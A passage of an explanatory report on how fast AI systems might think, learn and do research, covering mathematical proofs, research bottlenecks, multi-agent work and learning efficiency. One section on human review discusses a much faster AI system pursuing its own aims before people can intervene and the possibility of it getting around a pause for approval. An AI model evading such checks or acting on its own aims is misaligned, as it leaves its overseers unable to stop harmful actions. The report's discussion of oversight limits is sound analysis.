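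AIXI has no body and inherits no concepts, yet in theory it would find any law of physics that a program can express, given enough observations. Lerchner could reply that AIXI receives its observations already encoded as symbols, and that this encoding is the step he says computation can't supply. But someone who builds a robot with a camera supplies an encoding without supplying the concept of force. The barrier looks more convincing as a weakness of learning mainly from text than as a limit on all computation.

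### Models that have read only old books

Researchers have begun to build the models that Hassabis's test would need. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists smaller models whose knowledge stops in 1913, 1900, 1899 and 1875.

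So far, researchers have mostly tested how well these models predict text about events after their cutoff. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how well it predicted the wording. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that talkie needs about 41% more bits per byte to encode text from after its cutoff than text from before it. Meta's Llama 3.1, whose knowledge stops in 2023, shows almost the same increase, so later text is harder for a modern model too.

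Predicting a sentence about an invention is also much easier than inventing something. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether models like talkie could come up with the helicopter, photocopying or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation, but they have not reported such a test. They raise the same question about relativity but do not try to answer it.

A failure would prove little at this stage, since even a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the modern web would not be expected to produce a revolution in physics. Old text is also poor training material. A model learns only 30% as efficiently from software transcriptions of scanned pages as from human ones, though some automatic cleaning raises this to 70%. A success could be due to modern facts that leak into the collection through wrongly dated documents and introductions added later. Talkie has learned about the United Nations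 and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues plan much larger models, which would make the test more informative if they can stop the leaks.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics provides stronger evidence. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the claim that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line where one coordinate is ½. The location of these zeros controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March 2026 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unrelated areas.

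On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and independent experts confirmed it the next day. OpenAI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October, when it published hundreds of results at once.

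The quasi-Riemann proof seems to owe more to persistence than to new concepts. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says it uses many ideas that people had toyed with but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. In Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says he has since condensed the argument to half a page.

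At first sight, Keating thought the proof of the full hypothesis used "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. Alpöge had tried to write a version in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it.

The proof became easier to understand within two weeks. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, cut it to 76,000 lines in five days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the main argument in 15 steps. It connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. A central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be divisible by very large numbers,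 while another argument limits how big the objects can be. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page account on 2 December.

Mathematicians have studied all three subjects since the nineteenth century, and arguments that set divisibility against size are familiar in number theory. On this evidence, the proof fits the second of Tao's two possibilities, a new connection between existing areas. That judgement could change as mathematicians read the details.

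Claude must have been very good at choosing which steps to try, not just fast. Even if each line of the short proof had offered only two choices, a million-fold speed-up would have let an exhaustive search cover only 20 more of its 76,000 lines. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defends Alpöge with an image from another mathematician, Daniel Litt. In a library that holds every possible book, Alpöge found the one with the proof, which required knowing where to look.

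Speed still mattered. If each line of the original proof has about ten words, a typist working nonstop at 120 words per minute would need nearly three years just to copy it. Much of that length turned out to be unnecessary, but Claude was fast enough to get by without the tidier proof that a slower mind would have needed.

Alpöge supplied some of the judgement. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then overtook him and supplied key steps. Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. If that draft is correct, a person also reached the result, though not necessarily by the same route.

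The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" and comparing the work to strip-mining. The short accounts by Rubinstein and Holtz make his view look too pessimistic, since they give other mathematicians ideas to use elsewhere. They also show how much work remained after the proof was complete. It is still unclear whether AI can create new frameworks, which mathematicians call "theory building".

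Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring an existing set of ideas, and creating a new way of thinking. They put AI's achievements in the first two groups, and the Riemann proof seems to belong there as well. But the boundary isn't sharp. Einstein's theory of general relativity is no less admired for using a geometry of curved space that Riemann had introduced in 1854.

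The proof therefore weakens the claim that AI is superhuman only in speed and memory, because choosing the right connection among countless possibilities is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. It doesn't refute Lerchner, whose main concern is concepts that come from the physical world, whereas mathematicians had already defined everything the Riemann hypothesis refers to.

Physics would be a more direct test. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes an 83-page paper on quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released in November, after using about 400 million input and output tokens with GPT-6 Astra. His model of gravity in empty space gives finite answers where calculations usually produce infinities, and it reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems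 that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the paper a "publicity stunt". Lean could check the paper's mathematics, but testing whether its concepts describe the world would require observations.

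## What would hold back a much faster mind?

Testing a theory of quantum gravity takes observations, and a faster model would not make them arrive sooner. Most work includes steps like this, which take the same time however quickly anyone thinks. A formula from computer engineering shows how much these steps limit the overall speedup.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped, because part of every program has to run in sequence. Amdahl's law applies to any job in which only one part gets faster:

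S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

S is the speed-up of the whole job, p is the share of the original time that goes into the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Take a 40-week research project with 32 weeks of thinking and eight experiments that last a week each, so that p is 0.8. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes a little over two days, but the experiments still take eight weeks:

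1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.8

The project is only 4.8 times faster, and even instant thought would make it at most 5 times faster. The table shows the speed-up of the whole project when thinking takes up other shares of its time.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
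| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once thinking is about 100 times faster, the share of time spent thinking matters far more than further increases in speed. That share may be small in some kinds of science. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman considers a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time, so doing both 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%. But designing experiments, writing software and analysing data also involve thought, and a system that sped up these steps too would do better than the top row of the table. In pure mathematics, nearly all the work is thinking.

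### Changing the mix of work

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps of a job are fixed. A fast mind would have good reason to change them, because thinking would take it little time compared with running experiments. In the 40-week project, a mind 100 times faster than a person could do nearly two years' worth of human thinking during each one-week experiment, and could use that time to work out which experiments were worth running. If two of the eight were enough to settle the question, the project would take 2.3 weeks, making it 17 times faster than the original.

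Alternatively, it could run all eight experiments at once. The project would then take 1.3 weeks, a 30-fold speed-up, if the laboratory had enough equipment. But nobody could use the result of one experiment to design the next, so the project might need more experiments or a second round.

Simulation can sometimes replace an experiment. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 developed a method for predicting the structure of the protein shells of certain viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. In testing, the method accurately modelled 28 of 34 shells. Such predictions could save a lot of laboratory work, but someone still has to find out which ones are wrong.

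Engineers can also shorten the physical steps. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced a laboratory that goes from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the platform's six parts designs drugs with AI. The others include rapid chemical synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice. Blekhman takes this as support for his view, since most of the gain came from work on the slow steps. The example also shows that those steps were slower than they had to be, and a fast mind could look for more ways to save time.

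### Steps that resist hurrying

Genewein and colleagues list several limits that would bind even a superintelligence. One is that the physical world runs in real time. A trial that has to show whether a drug keeps patients healthy for five years takes at least five years. A mind that thinks 100 times faster than a person could do the equivalent of 500 years of thinking while it waited. Building things also takes time, energy and materials, so even a brilliant design for a chip factory produces no chips until someone builds the factory.

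Researchers could avoid more of these delays if they could simulate everything, but some systems are too unpredictable. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every day, a forecaster who measures today's conditions a million times more precisely gains only about 20 days of useful forecast. Faster calculation doesn't extend the forecast, because computing can't supply the missing information about the world. Genewein and colleagues expect similar trouble with living organisms, economies and societies.

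Other systems are predictable in principle but require too much computation to predict in practice. An exact simulation of n quantum particles with two possible states each may have to keep track of 2ⁿ numbers. As with the switches on the safe, a million times more computing power would let the simulation handle only about 20 more particles. Approximations often do much better, but scientists eventually have to test them against experiments.

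The speed of light matters little inside a compact machine but a great deal over long distances. Light takes about 0.13 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth and back. For a mind a million times faster than a person, that would be like waiting a day and a half for each reply. A mind that fast would have to fit into a small space, or its distant parts would have to work largely on their own.

### Kelly's doubt and Amodei's forecast

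Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks such delays would dominate. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the part of the online reading guide that covers Bostrom's chapter on how quickly machine intelligence might grow, he thinks faster human thought could not speed up progress much, because progress would soon have to wait for slower processes.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more optimistic. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية* cites his forecast, in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, that AI would let biologists and doctors make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He called this the "compressed 21st century".

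Amodei's essay accounts for the slow steps by asking how much each field would gain from more intelligence, given everything else it needs. He doubts that superintelligence would make particle physicists drastically better, because they already have plenty of theories and lack the data to choose between them. He has higher hopes for biology, where a few discoveries and tools have driven much of the progress. One of his examples is the gene-editing method CRISPR, which was held up by the lack of an idea. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

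Kelly and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about p. To progress ten times faster, biology must cut at least 90% of the time it now takes, whether by thinking faster, running fewer experiments or running more of them at once. This is plausible for finding tools like CRISPR, but much less so for proving that a treatment is safe over many years. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Amodei, speaking at an Anthropic event in June 2026, did not expect this speed-up within two years and said that it "might" come in a decade.

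### When ideas outrun tests

Early evidence from industry fits Kelly's point about bottlenecks. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports on a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences group. Of those surveyed, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, 21% in research analysis, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% in the wet lab, where scientists handle chemicals and living cells. The survey recorded opinions rather than time saved, but the results suggest that AI has so far helped least with the physical steps.

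If ideas arrive faster but tests do not, untested hypotheses pile up. Blekhman argues that the bottleneck then moves to the parts of a project that were already slow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the most important question for science funders, and warns that peer review needs help to keep functioning.

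A longer backlog need not mean slower science, since a scientist with 50 hypotheses can test the best five. AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* is more pessimistic. It compares speeding up the production of research to adding lanes to a motorway when the traffic is waiting at a toll booth. It argues that the number of papers published per year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while real progress stayed constant or slowed. Measures of progress are much harder to agree on than a count of papers, which weakens the comparison between the two, but it is still a fair warning against treating more output as more knowledge.

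Software companies have met the same problem. At Anthropic, the number of code changes that developers merged each day grew more than tenfold, and the system for tracking them became the biggest bottleneck in development. The company replaced that system in five months. Organisations can fix a bottleneck once they find it, but few laboratories could replace their slowest step that quickly.

### Copying and sharing experience

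Work can be finished sooner with many minds as well as with a faster one, and AI systems are easier to duplicate than people. It takes more than a decade to train a surgeon, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Genewein and colleagues point out that a computer can copy an AI system exactly, including everything it has learned, and can start or stop copies as the work requires.

Copies can also share what they learn after they are made. One can store a full record of its experience for others to train on. If the copies are similar enough, they can also combine the changes that learning makes to their internal numbers, so each benefits from the others' practice. If 1,000 robots each practised a task for an hour, they could in principle pool 1,000 hours of experience.

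Learning from a record, however, is not always as good as acting. Suppose a doctor skips a test because the patient has already had it elsewhere, but mentions this only on the phone. A system that learns from the written record may conclude that such patients don't need the test. Genewein and colleagues note that records of someone else's decisions can leave out the causes a learner needs to know.

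Amdahl's law also applies to copies, with s as the number of copies among which the work is divided. If 5% of a job can't be divided, no number of copies will make it more than 20 times faster. Real teams do worse, because their members have to divide the tasks, pass on results and avoid undoing each other's work. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to talk, while 1,000 agents form 499,500. A simple model adds a cost c for every agent:

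time = (1 − p) + p ÷ n + c × n

Suppose that 95% of a job can be divided among agents, and that coordinating each agent adds 0.01% of the original time. Ten agents then make the job about 7 times faster, and 100 make it about 14 times faster. With 1,000 agents, the speed-up falls back below 7 because coordination takes longer than the rest of the job. The speed-up falls for the same reason when a company splits a language model across too many chips.

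The cost c is a guess, and it may be much lower for machines than for people. Human organisations need layers of managers because no one can talk to thousands of colleagues. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee. But human groups also gain from having members who know different things. It is unclear how much near-identical copies can gain in this way, because adding more of them won't remove a blind spot they all share.

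Recent studies of multi-agent scaling, as Genewein and colleagues summarise them, examine how adding agents trades time against total tokens, and find that the result depends on how the group is organised and how well the task divides. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early commercial example, a research tool in which a lead Claude agent splits up a question and other Claude agents search for information in parallel. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* reports that the system beat a single agent by more than 90% in internal tests but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

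The developers attributed the improvement mainly to the extra computing. A single agent with the same number of tokens might also have done better, so it is hard to say how much the teamwork contributed. They also found the system less suitable for jobs where every step depends on the others, as often happens in programming. Without clear instructions, agents duplicated each other's work.

### Proofs that divide well

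The largest successes so far come from mathematics. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing such a proof means rewriting it in Lean, including every step that a human author would skip. Mathematicians expected this to take years.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formalization that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. During the work, people mostly contributed by giving an occasional instruction about which part to do next.

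The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps all the theorems and how they depend on each other. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build it, describes the platform as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent can look at the map, choose an unproved statement and work on it without knowing what the others are doing.

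Proofs have two features, rare in other jobs, that let agents divide the work with little coordination. Once the agents have fixed the exact wording of theorem A, one of them can use it to prove theorem B while another is still proving A. Lean also checks each piece separately, so no agent has to read another's work to know that it is sound.

Two months later, 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 did the job in 30 hours, according to Mediasat. That is about nine times faster, with between 10 and 40 times as many agents. This fits the expectation that each added agent contributes less than the last, but the comparison is loose because the newer agents also used a better and faster model.

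Some proofs are so long that formalizing them may suit machines better than people. One is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to 15,000 pages, according to Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*. One participant in a Lean community (2024) discussion thought that formalizing anything so long was a hopeless task to give people but a good challenge for AI, because the arguments need much less advanced machinery than Fermat's Last Theorem.

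In November, Axiom Math, a start-up that trains its own AI models for mathematics, announced that its agents had formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,650 pages on algebra and geometry. The company was at first unsure this would work, because so many of the results depend on one another. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the staff gave the agents only a loose hierarchy, and that the agents themselves found tasks they could do in parallel.

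These projects show that machines can already finish some intellectual work hundreds of times faster than people. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a community effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem and holds a five-year grant for it. If that work had taken five years, 11 days would be about 165 times faster and 30 hours nearly 1,500 times faster. But the agents had a finished proof to follow, an automatic check on every step and no experiments to wait for. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, only about what formalization can now do.

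Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 agents built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days, with drivers, storage, windows and a login screen. The agents could run tests to see whether a part worked, but passing a test is much weaker evidence than a proof. People would want to examine such a system before trusting it with a hospital's records.

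### How many readers does one machine need?

Human review is one of the slow steps, often by design. Drug companies are converging on a rule that a person must review anything a language model drafts before it goes to a regulator, according to R&D World.

Reading speed limits how far such a rule can be applied. Claude Opus 5 in its fast mode writes about 100 words per second, and an ordinary reader reads about four, so keeping up with one stream would take 25 people reading without a break. If each person works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, covering the stream would take a staff of 105. One model has written 1,100 words per second on special hardware, and keeping up with that would take a staff of more than 1,100.

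These figures cover only reading time. A reviewer also has to judge whether the text is right, which can take much longer. People cannot fully review the output of large groups of agents. The first Fermat project produced about six billion tokens, or about 4.5 billion words by the usual conversion. One person reading full-time for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 150 years to read them all, even if Lean were as easy to read as a novel.

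Nobody had to read the whole proof, because Lean checked the logic. People needed only to confirm that the final statement was Fermat's Last Theorem and that the proof relied on nothing beyond the standard axioms, and they had software to help with both. Without such a check, reviewers can read a sample, look only at the most important actions or ask another AI system to monitor the first. Each method saves time by trusting something that nobody has read. A sample can miss a rare but disastrous action, and a second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

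Human review becomes more tempting to drop as the machine gets faster. Suppose an agent takes 30 minutes to do a job and a person takes another 30 minutes to check it. Without the check, the work would go twice as fast. If the agent becomes 100 times faster, it needs 18 seconds, but the check still brings the total to just over half an hour. Dropping the check would now make the work about 100 times faster. A company that keeps its reviewers may find it hard to compete with one that doesn't, and the same is true of armies.

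The speed gap matters in arguments about catastrophic risk because people may be unable to review a much faster system's actions in time. Review lets people stop a harmful action before it happens. Without it, they learn of a mistake, or of a system pursuing its own aims, only from the results, some of which can't be undone. Even a warning may come too late. In the five minutes someone might take to read it and decide whether to intervene, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person, which Yudkowsky and Soares think physically possible, could do about five weeks of thinking.

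The limits on fast minds give people some protection. A hostile system that needed a new weapon or a factory would have to wait for experiments and construction, and people might notice. An attack that took place entirely on computer networks would give them much less time.

A digital mind can also wait for its reviewers. Genewein and colleagues observe that people can slow a computer down or halt it for as long as they like, and that a program can later resume exactly where it stopped. So an agent that works 100 times faster than its supervisor can still pause for approval before it deletes a database or sends money. The agent's owner loses time, and the pause protects people only if the agent can't get around it.

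## Does the brain still learn better than machines?

Speed lets a machine practise more, but its progress also depends on how much it learns from each try. A machine that practises 100 times faster than a person but needs 10,000 times as many tries will take 100 times as long to learn the same skill. Sample efficiency describes how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people have long seemed far ahead of machines in this respect. People also keep what they learn, while the network behind a chatbot normally stays the same however long someone talks to it. They have an advantage in physical tasks too, such as loading a washing machine. A machine that taught itself would have to catch up in these areas, though the gap is smaller than it was in the spring of 2026.

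### A child's words and a model's tokens

A child hears very roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 13. Most leading developers keep the size of their training data secret, but the Chinese company Alibaba said it trained its 2025 model family Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words. That is more than 270,000 times as many words as the 13-year-old has heard.

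The ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, because the model also learned far more than any 13-year-old knows, including programming, law and dozens of languages. A fairer test gives both the same amount of text. Since 2023, linguists and computer scientists have run the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, with a separate category for 10 million. Much of the text is the kind of language children hear or read, such as transcripts of adults talking to them, subtitles and children's stories. One test uses pairs of sentences such as "the keys to the cupboard are lost" and "the keys to the cupboard is lost". A model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability.

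In the first contest, the organisers reported, the winning design outperformed models trained on trillions of words. A network can therefore learn a good deal of English grammar from about as much text as a child receives in words. But the winners went through that text many times, which no child can do with a conversation, and in 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes. The 2024 results showed a strong link between the computing a team used and its score, so extra computing can partly make up for missing data. Methods that copied childhood more closely helped less. Many teams in the first contest trained their model on simple text before difficult text, mostly without success, and in 2024 no team that trained on pictures as well as words beat the organisers' baseline.

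These tests cover grammar and the understanding of short passages. A model trained on 100 million words can't write software or discuss contract law, whereas a person who has heard and read a few hundred million can learn to do either. Most of the difference in efficiency between people and models is in learning complex skills like these.

### What the eyes add

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

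16,000 h × 3,600 s/h × 2 × 10⁶ bytes/s ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At about four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By this count, the toddler and the model have had nearly the same amount of data, and the child no longer looks like a remarkably efficient learner. LeCun concludes instead that text alone will not lead to human-level AI and that machines need to learn from video and other sensory data.

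The answer depends almost entirely on where one counts the bits. The table uses the bit rates from earlier in this report and assumes that a four-year-old has heard about 20 million words.

| What one counts in a child's first four years | Bytes |
|---|---|
| What a person acts on, at 10 bits per second | 7 × 10⁷ |
| Words heard | 10⁸ |
| Signals in the optic nerves (LeCun) | 10¹⁴ |
| Signals in the eyes' cones, at 10⁹ bits per second | 7 × 10¹⁵ |

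Neither end of this range is a good measure of what a child could learn from. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before. The figure of 10 bits per second measures what people do, and a brain may learn from things it never acts on. Blind children are a problem for LeCun's argument, because they receive none of those 10¹⁴ bytes and still learn to speak and reason. Eyesight therefore can't be what makes people efficient learners of language. LeCun could answer that touch and hearing also carry plenty of data. That may be true of learning how objects behave, but counting those senses makes the total even harder to estimate.

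Evolution complicates the count further. A foal walks within hours of birth, so it must have got much of that skill from its genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes for the entire body. That is far too little to specify 10¹⁴ synapses one by one, let alone to store facts about the world. But it is enough for a general wiring plan, a set of drives and some very good rules for learning, which evolution tested over countless lifetimes. If that experience is added to the child's own, people do not look like efficient learners at all.

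Training a language model from scratch is therefore more like evolution and childhood combined than like an adult's learning. A comparison with an adult should use a model that is already trained and give both a task that is new to them.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, to measure it. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Leading models now solve 98.5% of these puzzles and about 95% of a harder second set, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

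The third version consists of small video games, which the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Chollet, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, and the controls are at most five keys, an undo button and a click. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and the player needs only what the designers call core knowledge, such as the understanding that objects persist and collide or that some things pursue aims. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

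The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. For each level it is

S = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the machine took and h is the number a fairly typical successful person took. If the person needed 10 actions and the machine 100, the machine gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking costs nothing, so the measure is of how much experience a player needs, whatever the amount of computing behind each move.

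The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. The designers kept games that met this standard. Six or more of the ten finished many of the games, but an average person would not finish them all.

At the launch in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. The standard setup in the table lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other column gives results with the memory tools that the model's maker provides. The standard scores for the two newest models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

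| Model | Month | Standard setup | Maker's memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The strongest models now learn these games from less experience than people do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, with its memory tools, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

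People are still cheaper than machines. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered all 55 games in the set that the foundation uses to test commercial models. The human testers received $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. If between two and six in ten attempts succeed, a completed game costs between $26 and $69, roughly a thirteenth to a fifth of the machine's price. Nearly all of that pays for the person's time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy the brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. The price of running models has been falling fast, so the difference may not last long.

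Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The foundation guards against memorised answers by keeping its test games secret and different from the published ones, but it can't stop a developer from training on thousands of invented games of the same general sort.

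People have played games before too, so familiarity alone doesn't make the comparison unfair. How far the ability carries over matters more, and the weaker models' results suggest that being good at one sort of unfamiliar problem need not make a model good at another. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solves 82% of the second set of grid puzzles but scores 2.6% on the games. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 78% and 5.8%. Inception's Mercury 3 Preview, a successor to the very fast diffusion model Mercury 2, scores 0.2% on the games.

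### Why new lessons erase old ones

A person who has learned such a game will still remember some of it next week, but a language model usually retains nothing, because its training ended before the game began. Developers could keep training the network as people use it, but neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it rapidly lost the ability to do the first.

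A network with only two parameters, or weights, is enough to show why. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the network has learned task A, which is to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), with both weights at 1. Task B is to output 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Since the second input is zero, only w₁ affects the error, and training raises it to 3. The network now gets B right, but it outputs 4 for A. Weights of 3 and −1 would have worked for both tasks, but training on B alone didn't lead to them because B's examples contain no information about A.

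Alternating between the two tasks does lead to 3 and −1. This is replay, which Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, describe as a common protection in robot learning. It requires storing old data and going through it again. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind proposed an alternative, which makes the weights that matter most for old tasks harder to change:

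total error = error on new task + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect it. The method needs no old data, but each new task leaves the network less freedom to learn.

The brain may also use replay. An influential 1995 theory holds that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records new experiences quickly and replays them later, partly during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them slowly alongside older knowledge. People forget things too, but learning Spanish doesn't make them forget arithmetic.

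A company training a new version of its model can avoid most of the damage by mixing old text with new. Lasting learning then happens in steps, when the company decides to train. Doing the same after each user's working day would be much harder, because someone would have to protect the model's other abilities and check that the altered version still behaved safely.

### Notes in place of memory

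Developers therefore mostly leave a model's weights unchanged and add information to its context, the text it can take into account at once. Everything in the context affects the model's answers. Software can also save notes outside the model and put them back into the context later, so the model works rather like someone who can't form new memories but keeps a good diary.

The ARC games show how much it matters that a model keeps a record of its earlier reasoning. The official test of GPT-5.6 Sol discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again from what remained. OpenAI then ran the model with two of its ordinary settings (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). One kept the earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling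 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official test. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. Chollet accepted such settings as fair because any customer can use them and OpenAI had not designed them for the test.

A diary can also hold a computer program, which is more precise than sentences. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. Claude models from before Opus 5 reached 99% this way without any change to their weights. The figure is weak evidence about new games, because the published games are easier than the secret ones and the team could study them. But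 the result does show that the older models could already do the reasoning once other software organised it for them.

These methods work about as well as one could hope within a single game, but they are much less proven over months. Each ARC game starts afresh, so the score doesn't measure whether a model that has played fifty games is any better at the next, or what it would still know after a year in an office. Compaction requires guessing which details will matter later, and the model must reread its notes whenever it needs them, which takes time and money. Even a perfect record of every piano lesson wouldn't enable a beginner to play, because some skills are hard to write down.

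A compromise is to change the network temporarily. In the 2024 ARC contest, teams had success with test-time training, which adjusts a model on the few examples that come with a puzzle before the model answers. Systems that used it helped raise the best contest score on the original puzzles to 53.5%. A team can discard the adjusted copy afterwards, which prevents forgetting but also loses whatever the model learned from the puzzle.

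### Hands and laundry

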